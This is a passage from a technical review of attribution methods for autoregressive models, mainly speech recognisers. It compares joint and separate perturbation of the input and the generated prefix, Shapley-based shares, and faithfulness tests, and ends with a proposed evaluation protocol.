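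It is also a poor assumption that long written reasoning has little redundancy. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) tested how well GPT-OSS, an open language model, could extract the answer to a competition mathematics problem from a chain of reasoning. Most of the words were dispensable, since deleting every letter from the chain and shuffling its lines lowered accuracy only from 91.3% to 83.3%. Masking only the few tokens that stated the answer lowered accuracy more, to 73.3%.

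*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cut steps from the end of correct reasoning and forced the model to answer. Across four models and two mathematics benchmarks, the models could lose more than 60% of the steps on average and still answer correctly. The paper treats this as redundancy in the reasoning. However, the question remained in the input, so the model may have solved the problem from the question instead of from the remaining steps. Masking the question as well would help separate redundancy within the reasoning from redundancy between the reasoning and the question.

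### Finding which elements overlap

Some methods calculate an interaction for each pair of elements. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, do this for image patches and text tokens. For patch i and token j, they choose a random set S of the other elements to leave visible and compute

Δ = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S),

where v is the model's score. This is the four-run check for one patch and one token, with some of the surrounding elements masked. MultiSHAP averages Δ over many random sets.

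If either element is enough, Δ is negative, the opposite sign from the four-run check. Wang and Wang call this interaction suppressive, but they use the same term for conflicting evidence, so a negative value alone doesn't establish redundancy. In one of their examples, a model correctly answers "no" to "Are both dogs white?" The interactions with the white dog are negative, which they interpret as the model discounting misleading evidence.

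The number of model runs MultiSHAP needs grows with the product of the numbers of random sets, patches and tokens. With 49 patches, it took 17.5 seconds per example on a laptop for 32 random sets and 70 seconds for 128. Explaining one token of a two-second recording with 1,000 patches and a seven-token prefix would take on the order of 224,000 runs for 32 sets. SPES uses about a tenth as many runs to explain the whole transcript.

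The results so far are also hard to interpret. In Wang and Wang's experiments, the average share of total interaction strength that was positive was between 0.52 and 0.56 on all four datasets. Random errors around zero would give a share of about 0.5, so these averages are weak evidence that the individual interactions are real. The text in these experiments was a question or a caption, not a generated prefix.

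Searching for a set of elements to mask together avoids scoring every pair. Chang and colleagues do this within a prompt. Their method starts with the k tokens that have the largest gradients, then repeatedly swaps a token in the set for one outside it, keeping a swap only if it lowers the probability of the original output. The set could also include generated tokens. But if there are ten exact copies of the same information, masking the eighth or ninth doesn't lower the probability, so the probability can't guide the search until it happens to find the last copy.

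For "contenta", an approach that takes less compute is to make two audio maps, one with "curiosa" present in every run and one with it masked in every run. This is the comparison suggested for "next" in speech recognition. Patches that score much higher in the second map probably contain the information that "curiosa" duplicated. With SPES's settings, this takes 40,000 audio runs.

The analyst has to suspect in advance that "curiosa" is relevant, because the ordinary token map gives it a score near zero. Masking the whole prefix for the second map removes the need to guess, but the decoder may then fail to continue from the right point in the recording.

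## Comparing the importance of two sides of unequal size

Separate perturbation produces two saliency maps, and an analyst will naturally want to know which side mattered more. For our recording, this means comparing about 1,000 audio patch scores with seven token scores.

Adding up the scores on each side doesn't work for maps like those of SPES, because each score includes part of the other elements' effects. If the effects add and a side has a total effect of E, its n scores sum to

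(1 − p + np) × E.

With 1,000 audio patches and a masking probability of 0.5, the scores sum to 500.5 × E. With seven prefix tokens and a probability of 0.4, they sum to 3.4 × E. If the audio and the prefix had the same total effect E, the audio's sum would therefore be 147 times as large. Comparing the average score on each side works better here (0.50 × E against 0.49 × E), but only because the effects add and the two masking probabilities are similar.

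### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides what a group earns among its members. For a saliency map, the members are the elements and the earnings are the model's score for the prediction. We start with everything masked and restore the elements one at a time in random order. An element's Shapley value is the average change in the score at the moment it returns, taken over every possible order. Writing v(S) for the score when only the elements in S are visible, the value of element j is

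φ_j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × (v(S with j) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out j. The fraction in square brackets is the proportion of orders in which exactly the elements of S return before j.

*MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) uses Shapley values to compare the importance of images and text, because these values have properties that other importance scores lack. Elements that contribute equally get equal values, an element that never changes the score gets zero, and all the values sum to the whole effect. We can therefore add up the values on each side to get two shares of the same total.

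### How the number of elements changes the answer

These shares can still depend on how finely we divide each side. If a prediction needs every element, the score is 1 when everything is visible and 0 otherwise. Whatever order we restore the elements in, the score changes only when the last one returns, and each element is equally likely to be last. With five tokens and five patches, each element therefore gets 10% and each side gets half.

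Dividing the same audio into 2,500 patches gives each of the 2,505 elements about 0.04%, so the five tokens get 0.2% in total. The model and the recording are the same as before, and the prediction still fails if a single token is missing.

Finer patches can also lower the audio's share. Suppose the prediction needs one particular token and any one of several patches that carry the same information. The audio gets the credit only when the token returns before every patch, which happens in half of the orders with one patch but in only a tenth of them with nine.

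| What the prediction needs | Tokens | Patches | Tokens' share, by element | Tokens' share, one player per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every element | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Every element | 5 | 2,500 | 0.2% | 50% |
| The token and any one patch | 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| The token and any one patch | 1 | 9 | 90% | 50% |

The last column treats each side as a single player, masking or restoring it as a whole. The side restored last then gets all the credit, so averaged over the two orders, each side gets half regardless of the number of patches.

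This problem doesn't arise when effects are additive. Each element's Shapley value is then its own effect, and if we cut a patch into 500 pieces, their values add up to that of the original patch. Interactions within one side don't cause the problem either, because the credit stays on that side. The number of elements matters only when masking something on one side changes the effect of something on the other. The four-run check is a quick way to look for such interactions. If it finds a large one, the shares probably depend on how we divided the two sides into elements.

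### Matching the number of elements

MM-SHAP deals with the imbalance by making the two sides similar in number. Parcalabescu and Frank divide the image into more and smaller patches when the text is long, and into fewer and larger ones when it is short. Most of their examples had 16 patches. They mask patches and words in the same runs, ignore the sign of each Shapley value, and report the text's share:

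text share = Σ |φ_j| over the text / Σ |φ_j| over the text and the image

Calculating the values exactly would require testing every combination of masked elements, which is over four billion combinations for 16 patches and 16 words. The values are instead estimated from a random sample of 2n + 1 combinations, where n is the total number of patches and words, or 65 combinations in this case.

On VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models can match images with captions, the text's share averaged 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. Parcalabescu and Frank prefer this measure to the drop in accuracy when the image is missing. A model that correctly rejects a caption about a cat for a picture of a dog would probably also reject it for a blank image, so accuracy would stay the same even if the model had used the picture.

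*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extended the method to models that generate text. It computes a separate set of Shapley values for the input for each generated token, divides each set by the sum of its absolute values so that all tokens count equally, and averages the results over the output. Prompts made the text longer, so most examples now had 36 image patches. All four models tested, each with 7 billion parameters, relied more on the text than on the image. The image contributed more when the models explained their answers than when they gave them.

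Parcalabescu and Frank compute this average from signed values and drop the signs only afterwards. A patch that contributes +0.4 to one token and −0.4 to another therefore ends up with zero. Someone explaining a single token can avoid this cancellation by using only that token's values.

Matching the numbers makes the comparison less arbitrary, but the result still depends on how we divide the two sides. If there are five tokens and five audio patches, and the prediction needs one particular token and any one of the patches, that token gets five sixths of the credit, although the model needs the audio just as much.

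Another reason to keep the number of patches small is that, once we ignore the signs, extra elements can increase a side's total even if the effects are additive. If the two halves of a patch contribute +0.3 and −0.3, the whole patch contributes nothing, but the halves count for 0.6. Sampling errors also accumulate. With an average error of 0.001, 2,500 irrelevant patches would add 2.5 to the audio's total, more than the total for five tokens worth 0.2 each. With 16 patches, the errors would add only 0.016.

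Both studies compare an image with text in the input. The method would be awkward for comparing the input with the generated prefix because the prefix grows with every token. We would have to divide the audio into two patches to explain "what" and seven to explain the question mark. Patches that large couldn't separate one word from the next, and the two shares would be hard to compare.

The comparison also depends on which side the special tokens belong to. Parcalabescu and Frank gave no score to the markers that separate or summarise the image and the text in their 2022 models, because those markers combine information from both. SPES counts the start marker as part of the prefix, and this marker often scores high. An analyst comparing the two sides should decide whether to include that score in the total.

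### Masking each side as a whole

VTRACE, from September 2026, separates the question of how much each side matters from the question of which elements matter within it. Yuan and colleagues mask the whole image, then the whole text of the prompt, then both, and measure how far the log probability of the response falls each time. They divide the combined effect using Shapley values for two players:

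φ_image = (D_image + D_both − D_text) / 2

φ_text = (D_text + D_both − D_image) / 2

For an invented example, let the drops be 1 without the image, 4 without the text and 7 without either. Then

- φ_image = (1 + 7 − 4) / 2 = 2
- φ_text = (4 + 7 − 1) / 2 = 5

and the two values add up to the full drop of 7. Masking the image costs 1 while the text is present, but 3 if the text is already missing, because the drop increases from 4 to 7. The image's value of 2 is the average. The text's value of 5 is likewise the average of 4 and 6.

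Scores for individual image patches and words come from VTRACE's path aggregation. To make these agree with the whole-side values, Yuan and colleagues multiply every image score by

λ = s / (1 − s) × (sum of the text scores / sum of the image scores),

where s is the image's share of the effect, here 2/7. Suppose the original scores sum to 0.5 for the image and 2.0 for the text. Then λ is 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and the image scores now sum to 0.8, which is 2/7 of the new total of 2.8. A patch that scored 0.05 moves up to 0.08 and overtakes a word with 0.07. The order within the image stays the same, as does the order within the text.

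This requires only three extra runs of the model, and the number of patches doesn't affect the two shares. Yuan and colleagues found that skipping the step made the joint ranking slightly less faithful (deletion score of 0.200 instead of 0.187, where lower is better).

If the image misleads the model, masking it can make the response more likely, so the image's value may be negative. For example, with drops of −1 for the image, 4 for the text and 2 for both, φ_image is −1.5. A negative share can't be used for rescaling, so VTRACE keeps the original scores whenever either value, or either sum of scores, isn't positive.

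The two values also don't show how the sides interact. In the earlier Italian example, both values are 2.5 whether either side alone is enough or both sides are needed, so the three drops are worth reporting too.

Yuan and colleagues compare the image with the prompt and keep the generated response fixed, so using the same formulas to compare the input with the generated prefix extends VTRACE beyond what their experiments test. For a speech recogniser, D_image would become the drop without the audio and D_text the drop without the prefix, both measured on the token we want to explain. Masking the whole prefix may also make the decoder lose its place in the recording, which would increase the prefix's share. This increase would reflect a real effect of the prefix, but it wouldn't show that the words themselves suggested the next token.

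Before rescaling SPES scores, the analyst would need to correct them for the effects of other elements. The analyst can do this by subtracting, from each element's score, the average result of the runs in which that element stayed visible. In the earlier example with three prefix tokens, "So" scored 0.40 and the runs that kept it averaged 0.35, so its own effect is 0.05. This correction needs no new runs, but it is exact only if the effects are additive and the analyst has tried every combination.

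Even when the shares are correct, we should be careful about ranking patches against tokens. If 1,000 patches account for 2/7 of the effect and seven tokens for 5/7, the average patch gets about 0.03% and the average token about 10%. Most of that difference comes from cutting the audio into such small pieces.

### Nested values

VTRACE uses Shapley values for the whole sides but a different method for the elements within them. The Owen value applies the Shapley idea at both levels. It puts the elements into groups and uses only orders in which all the elements of one group return before those of the next. The order of the groups is random, as is the order of the elements within each group.

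With only two groups, the prefix tokens return either after all of the audio or before any of it. A token's Owen value is therefore

A token's score is the average of two Shapley values computed among the tokens, one with the audio intact and one with the audio fully masked.

The formula for a patch is the same with the sides exchanged. The values on one side always add up to that side's two-player value. When the prediction needs all five tokens and all 2,500 patches, each side gets half, so each token gets 10% and each patch gets 0.02%.

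To continue the example with drops of 1, 4 and 7, let the audio take the place of the image and a prefix of two tokens, a and b, take the place of the text. The prefix is worth 4 with the audio intact and 6 with it masked. Suppose its tokens divide these amounts as follows:

| Token | Audio intact | Audio masked | Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 5 |

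Token b gains credit because it matters more without the audio, perhaps since it repeats something in the recording. Rescaling as in VTRACE would keep the ratio of the original scores. If that were the ratio with the audio intact, a would get 3.75 and b 1.25.

The formula also suggests a compromise between joint and separate perturbation. Some runs would perturb one side with the other intact, as in separate perturbation, and the rest would perturb it with the other fully masked, so no run would randomly mask both patches and tokens. This would avoid the sampling noise that random prefix masks add to an audio map, while still giving credit for information that both sides contain. It would take about twice as many runs. SPES's averages aren't Shapley values, but the analyst could approximate this compromise by making a second pair of maps, using the same masks but with the other side fully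 masked, and averaging it with the usual pair.

The grouping can have more levels. For a vision-language model, the top level could separate the input from the generated prefix, and the next could split the input into the image and the prompt. If a prediction needs all three, the prefix gets half the credit, and the image and the prompt get a quarter each. Treating them as three equal players would give each a third. Nesting therefore removes the dependence on the number of patches, but the result still depends on how the groups are chosen. A comparison of the input with the prefix should use those two as the top-level groups.

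### How SPES puts both maps on one scale

SPES first standardises each map by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. It then rescales the two maps for each token to a shared range from 0 to 1. Fucci and colleagues write that the result reflects the relative importance of the audio and the previous tokens.

The arithmetic doesn't support this interpretation, because standardising removes the overall size of each side's effect. Take two invented sets of scores for a five-token prefix:

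| | Scores | Average | Standard deviation | Standard scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prefix | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2 |
| Strong prefix | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 2 | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 2 |

The prefix matters 100 times as much in the second row, but the standard scores are identical. Rescaling the scores together with the audio map can't recover the difference.

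The number of elements also limits how high a standard score can be. The most extreme map has one element with score a and n − 1 elements with score zero. Its average is a/n and its standard deviation is a√(n − 1)/n, so the top element's standard score is

(a − a/n) / (a√(n − 1)/n) = √(n − 1).

For five tokens the limit is 2, which both prefixes in the table reach. Five seconds of audio has 40,000 elements (500 time steps by 80 frequency channels), so the limit is about 200. Real audio maps stay well below that, because SPES masks elements in patches and many patches usually matter. If a single patch of 20 elements stood out, each would have a standard score of about 45. If a tenth of the spectrogram stood out equally, the score would be 3.

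These cases lead to very different scores for the same prefix. Suppose one of five tokens is important and the others aren't, which gives it a standard score of 2. If a tenth of the audio stands out, the token scores 0.71 on the shared scale and the important audio scores 1. If only one patch stands out, the token scores about 0.06. The two cases differ only in how concentrated the audio map is, so the token's effect on the prediction could be the same in both.

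Even in an audio map of pure noise, some patches can outrank every token in a short prefix. Among 2,000 patches with random, normally distributed scores, the highest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. A token can be at most 2 standard deviations above the average in a five-token prefix, and at most about 2.4 in the seven-token prefix of our question mark. On the shared scale, a random patch could therefore score higher than the token "what".

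The limit rises as the prefix gets longer, from 1 for two tokens to 3 for ten and 7 for 50. Tokens can therefore appear to become more important towards the end of a sentence only because there are more of them, and a reader could easily mistake this for the model relying more on what it has already generated. The recogniser's first prediction can't be standardised without a special rule, because its prefix contains only the start marker and the standard deviation of a single value is zero.

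None of this changes the order of the patches within an audio map or of the tokens within a token map. It therefore doesn't affect Fucci and colleagues' finding that "What" often ranks highest for the question mark, which compares tokens only with other tokens. They also tested standardising, but only to see whether it improved the audio maps for whole sentences, not whether the shared scale identifies the more important side.

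It would be safer to show the two maps on separate scales and report the effect of masking each whole side next to them. SPES measures both sides by KL divergence, so their values are in the same units before normalisation, and the analyst can use these values to divide the effect as VTRACE does.

### Dividing relevance in one pass

Research on machine translation compared the two sides without masking anything. The technique that Voita and colleagues used in 2020 to trace predictions back to the source and the prefix is called layer-wise relevance propagation. It begins with the raw score of the predicted token and passes it back one layer at a time. At each step, it divides the relevance R_j of a unit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. Leaving out a constant term, the rule is

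relevance passed from j to i = R_j × z⁺_ij / Σ z⁺_kj,

where z⁺_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, or zero if it is negative. A unit with relevance 1 and contributions of 3, 1 and −2 would pass back 0.75, 0.25 and nothing. The total stays the same all the way back. In the decoder, some of it passes to the encoder at every layer and ends up on the source tokens, while the rest ends up on the prefix.

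Voita and colleagues ignored negative contributions because the maps didn't look reasonable in preliminary tests that gave them equal weight. The shares therefore describe support for the chosen token and leave out evidence against it.

Unequal numbers can also affect this method, because operations such as the softmax in attention divide part of the relevance equally among all the inputs. Voita and colleagues compared only sentences of the same length, with 20 source tokens and 23 target tokens in one set, and found the same patterns at other lengths. An encoder-decoder model limits the problem further, because its source and prefix tokens pass through different attention operations. In a language model that reads both as one sequence, they would share an operation, and we would expect the longer side to receive more of the equally divided relevance.

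Their models were small by today's standards and were trained on 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs. The source's share was higher in models with more training data. During training, it fell, then rose, then changed very little.

Voita and colleagues also tested a suspected cause of hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. Translation models usually learn from prefixes written by people, but when they translate, they continue their own, which may contain mistakes. Researchers suspected that this mismatch made models rely too much on the prefix. Two changes to training that reduce the mismatch increased the source's share. One trained the model on its own candidate translations, and the other replaced 10% of the target words with random ones.

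*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) introduced ALTI+, which works forwards through the layers. The output of an attention layer is a sum of vectors, and ALTI+ gives each vector a share based on how close it is to that sum. It then multiplies the shares of successive layers to trace them back to the original tokens.

ALTI+ comes close to treating the prefix as one player. When a decoder layer combines the two sides, information from the prefix arrives in a single vector, alongside one vector for each source token. ALTI+ first calculates the prefix vector's share and then divides that share among the prefix tokens, so a longer prefix doesn't automatically get a larger share.

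Ferrando and colleagues used the method to study hallucinations directly. They added an unknown-word token to the prefix of a German–English model and selected sentences whose translations had been reasonable but became almost unrelated to the reference. The source's share dropped in these translations. In a multilingual model, it was also much lower when translating from English into Zulu and Xhosa than in the other direction. They suggested that the model had seen so little of these languages in training that a prefix in either of them affected it much like the added token.

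Both methods produce shares that sum to one, so they can't distinguish two sides that duplicate each other from two that are both necessary. Telling these cases apart requires masking. ALTI+ also does not cover the final step, in which the model turns its internal representation into a probability for each word. It can show that a translation model used "curiosa" when it wrote "contenta", but not whether "curiosa" made the feminine form more likely than the masculine.

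## Testing whether the explanation is faithful

Deletion and insertion tests check a saliency map by masking elements in the order of their scores. An analyst who chose whether to mask the input, the generated tokens, or both when making the map must therefore choose again for the test, and this second choice can determine which map looks better.

### Matching the test to the scores

Nguyen proposes that these tests should perturb only the elements that could receive a score, keep everything else fixed, and measure the quantity that the scores explain. If the scores explain a whole reply, the test should recalculate the probability of the original reply instead of letting the model write a new one.

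For the question mark in our recording, the rule leads to three tests:

| Scores to test | What to remove, highest score first | What to keep intact |
|---|---|---|
| Audio map | Patches of the spectrogram | All seven prefix tokens |
| Token map | Prefix tokens | The whole recording |
| Combined ranking | Patches and tokens in a single order | Neither side |

SPES explains the KL divergence, so all three tests should measure it at the question mark. The divergence grows as elements are removed, and with a good map, it grows early.

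The audio and token tests each check only their own set of scores, and both miss information that the audio and the prefix share.

Neither of these tests measures how much the input or the generated tokens matter to the prediction. Yuan and colleagues, for example, rescale every curve so that the intact input scores 1 and the fully masked input scores 0. Suppose masking all the audio lowers the probability of the question mark from 0.90 to 0.85, while masking the whole prefix lowers it to 0.10. After rescaling, both curves run from 1 to 0, and a well-ordered audio map can score as well as a well-ordered token map.

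A token map is also hard to test on one prediction. When the recogniser predicts "what", the prefix contains only two tokens, the start marker and "So", and a random order is right half the time. Seven tokens have 5,040 possible orders, but the test still has only seven steps, so the analyst needs to average over many predictions.

The combined test checks both the order within each side and the relative scale of the two sides, so a bad result doesn't show which of these is wrong. A one-sided test can't detect a wrong scale. When Yuan and colleagues left out VTRACE's rescaling step, the combined ranking of image and text got worse, but the image-only results stayed at 0.631 for insertion and 0.327 for deletion.

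The deletion test for SPES departs from the rule because it measures the word error rate of a new transcript. Fucci and colleagues chose it over an earlier test by Trinh and Mandel, which added noise to the audio most important for one word and checked that only that word changed. Even a perfect map can fail the earlier test when the recogniser is autoregressive, because one wrong word changes the prefix for all later words.

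Keeping the original transcript as the prefix would avoid this problem. To test the map for "next", the analyst would delete the map's top patches and measure the prediction after "So what was the", even if the recogniser would now transcribe those words differently. This method would also test each token's map separately. The word error rate remains useful for finding out which sounds the recogniser needs to produce a usable transcript.

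These tests are needed even when the scores add up to the total effect. Nguyen found only a weak correlation between how far the Integrated Gradients scores missed the total and how well their ranking did (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

### When the test changes the winner

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE and seven other methods in two ways. Their image-only test blurs patches of the image, and their joint test also replaces words of the question with padding. Both tests keep the generated response fixed, so neither masks the prefix. Each test removes or restores its elements in up to 20 groups and measures the average log probability of the original response, converted back into a probability.

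On MMStar, a set of questions that require looking at an image, the test decides whether AttnLRP or FlashTrace comes out ahead. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B:

| Test | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | AttnLRP | 0.563 | 0.384 |
| Image only | FlashTrace | 0.555 | 0.394 |
| Image and prompt | AttnLRP | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Image and prompt | FlashTrace | 0.554 | 0.204 |

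This shows that the ranking of two sets of scores can reverse when only the test changes. It doesn't compare joint and separate perturbation, because neither method calculates its scores by masking.

The reversal is not general. Here are the winners on all six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Image only | Image and prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
| MMMU-Pro | AttnLRP | FlashTrace |
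| VisualPuzzles | AttnLRP | Split |
| MathVista | FlashTrace | FlashTrace |
| MMMU | FlashTrace | FlashTrace |
| MathVerse | FlashTrace | FlashTrace |

"Split" means that FlashTrace scored better on insertion (0.530 to 0.529) and AttnLRP scored better on deletion (0.255 to 0.268). Several other margins are also tiny, such as 0.600 to 0.599 for image-only insertion on MathVista.

Yuan and colleagues also tested three other models on three of the benchmarks each. Across all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, I count a complete reversal in only three, all with Qwen models.

 

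The reversal on MMStar recurs with Qwen3-VL-4B, but FlashTrace wins both tests there with InternVL3.5-8B.

The direction of the shift also depends on the model. In 17 of 18 comparisons with the two Qwen models, FlashTrace did better relative to AttnLRP in the joint test than in the other one. With the two InternVL models, the shift usually went the other way. The two tests rescale their curves over different ranges, so the sizes of these shifts aren't strictly comparable.

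The result also depends on the measure. A variant called MAS additionally penalises a map when the share of its total score removed doesn't match the share of the effect. Under MAS, FlashTrace already leads the image-only test on MMStar, so the reversal disappears.

Other pairs of methods differ more between the two tests. On MMStar, ReAGent, which replaces tokens with plausible alternatives, scored slightly higher than the gradient-based HETA on image-only insertion (0.505 to 0.497) but much lower in the joint test (0.371 to 0.489). However, VTRACE came first in both tests on all six benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B, so the choice of test doesn't always affect which method ranks first.

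### Why each procedure may win its own test

A deletion test that removes only input tokens or only generated tokens resembles separate perturbation, which also leaves the other set intact, while a test that removes tokens from both resembles joint perturbation. Each method may therefore do better on the test that matches how it perturbs tokens.

The Italian translation shows how this can happen. Suppose the model's score for "contenta" is 6. Masking both the speaker's voice and the token "curiosa" lowers the score by 5, but masking only one of them doesn't change it. Masking another patch of audio always lowers the score by 1. With every combination of masks and a masking probability of 0.5, separate perturbation assigns 1 to the other patch, 0.5 to the voice and 0 to "curiosa". Joint perturbation assigns 3 to the voice, 3 to "curiosa" and 2.25 to the other patch.

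Deleting the elements in these two orders changes the model's score as follows:

| Deletion test | Scores used | Model's score after each removal | Average height of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio only | Separate | 6, 5, 5 | 5.25 |
| Audio only | Joint | 6, 6, 5 | 5.75 |
| Audio and prefix | Separate | 6, 5, 5, 0 | 4.33 |
| Audio and prefix | Joint | 6, 6, 1, 0 | 3.33 |

Lower scores are better, so each procedure scores better on its own test. Both sets of scores are accurate. The separate scores measure what each element of the input or the generated tokens adds while the other side is intact, and the joint scores also include what it adds when the other side is perturbed. Neither test alone can show which procedure is more faithful.

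A win for either procedure is more informative on the other procedure's test than on its own. The SPES comparison doesn't include such a win, because its test removed only audio and therefore favoured separate perturbation.

Separate scores have another disadvantage in a combined test. They come from two sets of runs and may not share a meaningful scale, so they could do worse than joint scores simply because the combined ranking puts all the tokens too high or too low. The analyst can avoid this by removing the same share of the patches and the tokens at every step, such as the top fifth of each. The test then depends only on how the patches are ranked among themselves and how the tokens are ranked among themselves.

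### Unnatural inputs

Masking can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is unusual, not because the masked element was important.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with text. They took 200 sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, and recorded how unlikely each was according to a small language model, Gemma-2b. They counted an altered sentence as unnatural if it was less likely than 99% of the originals. The ranges below cover three attribution methods, each of which chose the words to replace:

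| Replacement | Unnatural for the instruction-tuned model | Unnatural for the model fine-tuned on the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| A mask token | 93–99% | below 1% |
| Deleting the word | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Hiding the word from attention | 63–81% | 0.1% or less |
| Newly generated words | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

When words were deleted, the share of unnatural sentences ranged from 20% when a gradient method chose the words to 81% when KernelSHAP, which is based on Shapley values, chose them. Unnatural inputs therefore don't affect all methods equally, and a comparison between methods may partly measure how unnatural the inputs are.

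Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to odd text, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh point out, so its own probabilities may no longer indicate that a sentence is unnatural. The low figures for the fine-tuned model therefore don't prove that it handles gaps well.

One recommended test replaces important words with generated ones. A second language model, the editor, receives the sentence with the highest-scoring 10% of its tokens masked and fills the gaps with words meant to change the first model's answer. If the answer stays the same, the editor tries again with 20%, and so on up to 50%. Better attribution scores should let the editor change the answer with fewer replacements. The rankings of attribution methods agreed well across three different editors, but for the instruction-tuned model they agreed poorly across the simpler replacements.

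The gains over choosing words at random were modest. On the film reviews, with one of the editors, the best method needed to mask 33% of the tokens in the fine-tuned model's input, compared with 45% for a random choice. For the instruction-tuned model, the figures were 41% and 45%. On news articles, no method consistently beat a random choice for the instruction-tuned model.

In our recording, an editor could change the prefix from "So what was the next step" to "So that was the next step", which should turn the question mark into a full stop. But changing "what" to "when" would leave a question, so "what" would look unimportant. The results differ because replacing a word measures the effect of swapping it for another specific word, while masking is meant to measure the effect of its absence.

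Speech adds a further difficulty because a natural prefix can still make an unnatural pair with the audio. For example, "So that was the next step" is a natural sentence, but it conflicts with a recording in which the speaker says "what". Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tested only text classification, so their results don't show how well generated replacements would work for a prefix.

The audio masks in SPES roughly match the gaps in the recogniser's training audio. However, those gaps covered whole bands of time or frequency, while SPES hides irregular patches, and the last steps of a deletion test leave almost no audio.

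The zeroed token vectors have no such match in the training that Fucci and colleagues describe. The closest thing is dropout, which sets random individual numbers inside the network to zero with a probability of 0.1. A token's vector has 512 numbers, so dropout would practically never blank a whole token. A deletion test on the prefix may therefore partly measure how the recogniser reacts to blanked tokens. Joint perturbation combines these blanks with gaps in the audio, which could make it look worse than it would with a better replacement than zeros.

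Training a recogniser with occasional blanks in the prefix would make the comparison fairer, but the result would apply to the new recogniser rather than the original. An easier check is to repeat the test with a different replacement, such as a padding token or a plausible alternative word. If the better-scoring procedure changes, the result depends on the replacement and isn't evidence for either procedure.

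### How repeatable the maps are

A map can't be a reliable guide to the model if repeating the calculation gives a different map. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, using models that identify a speaker, the speaker's gender or the intent of a spoken command. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model nine times for each task, changing only the random seed, and compared the top 20% of each map across all 36 pairs of models. Two random maps would overlap by about 20%.

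The models were at least 99% accurate and agreed on nearly every recording, but their maps overlapped by less than 60% for most combinations of task, method and type of input. LIME, which uses random masks, was often barely above chance when it masked 10-millisecond spans. Averaging the scores over whole words afterwards didn't help much.

Masking whole words from the start helped for spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. It didn't give consistently reliable maps for gender or speaker identity, perhaps because evidence for these is spread throughout the recording. Shen and colleagues suggest that the effects of very small pieces of audio are weak and noisy, which is also a concern for the patches in SPES.

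These results come from classifiers, which have no generated prefix. Each seed also produced a different model, and two models can be equally accurate while relying on different sounds, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. For joint and separate perturbation, the analyst should first repeat the explanation on the same model with new random masks, so that any disagreement must come from the masks.

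### A test protocol

A fair comparison gives both procedures the same number of runs and chooses the masking probabilities for each on recordings that are not used in the tests. Each test keeps the original transcript as the prefix, except for any tokens it masks, and measures the KL divergence for one predicted token at a time.

1. Delete patches of audio while the prefix stays intact. This test favours separate perturbation, so a joint map that does equally well is strong evidence for joint perturbation. A win for the separate map is weaker evidence, though it matters if the analyst only wants to know what the audio adds to the existing prefix.

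2. Delete prefix tokens while the audio stays intact. If the joint token map wins here but the joint audio map lost the previous test, the analyst can take the token scores from joint runs and the audio scores from separate ones. If the separate map wins both tests, there is little reason to use joint runs for either side on its own.

3. Delete the same share of both sides at each step. A win for the separate scores is strong evidence for separate perturbation, since this test favours joint scores. A win for the joint scores supports joint perturbation if it comes mainly from predictions where the four-run check finds redundancy.

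4. Repeat the deletions in random order. Nguyen used five random orders for each prediction, and the Integrated Gradients ranking beat them less often for insertion (78% of predictions) than for deletion. Randomly scattered patches leave their neighbours in place, so the analyst should also shift each real audio map along the recording, which keeps its shape but points it at the wrong sounds. If only one procedure clearly beats these baselines, that speaks for it. If neither does, the difference between them means little.

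5. Make each map again with new random masks, perhaps five times, and compare the top 20%. If the joint maps disagree with one another while the separate maps agree, that speaks for separate perturbation at this number of runs. If the joint maps agree with one another but differ from the separate maps, noise isn't the reason, and the test on both sides becomes the important one.

6. Double the number of runs for both procedures, which reduces random error by about 29%. If the joint scores improve much more than the separate ones, joint perturbation may be worth its extra cost. If they stay behind and hardly improve, the case for separate perturbation is stronger, because more computing time is unlikely to help.

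7. Group the results by the length of the prefix, using early and late tokens from the same recordings so that the number of patches stays the same. Fucci and colleagues grouped theirs by the length of the recording, which changes both. If the joint audio map falls further behind as the prefix grows, that speaks for separate perturbation on later tokens. If the joint scores gain ground in the test on both sides, the generated text is probably duplicating more of the input, which speaks for joint perturbation on those tokens.
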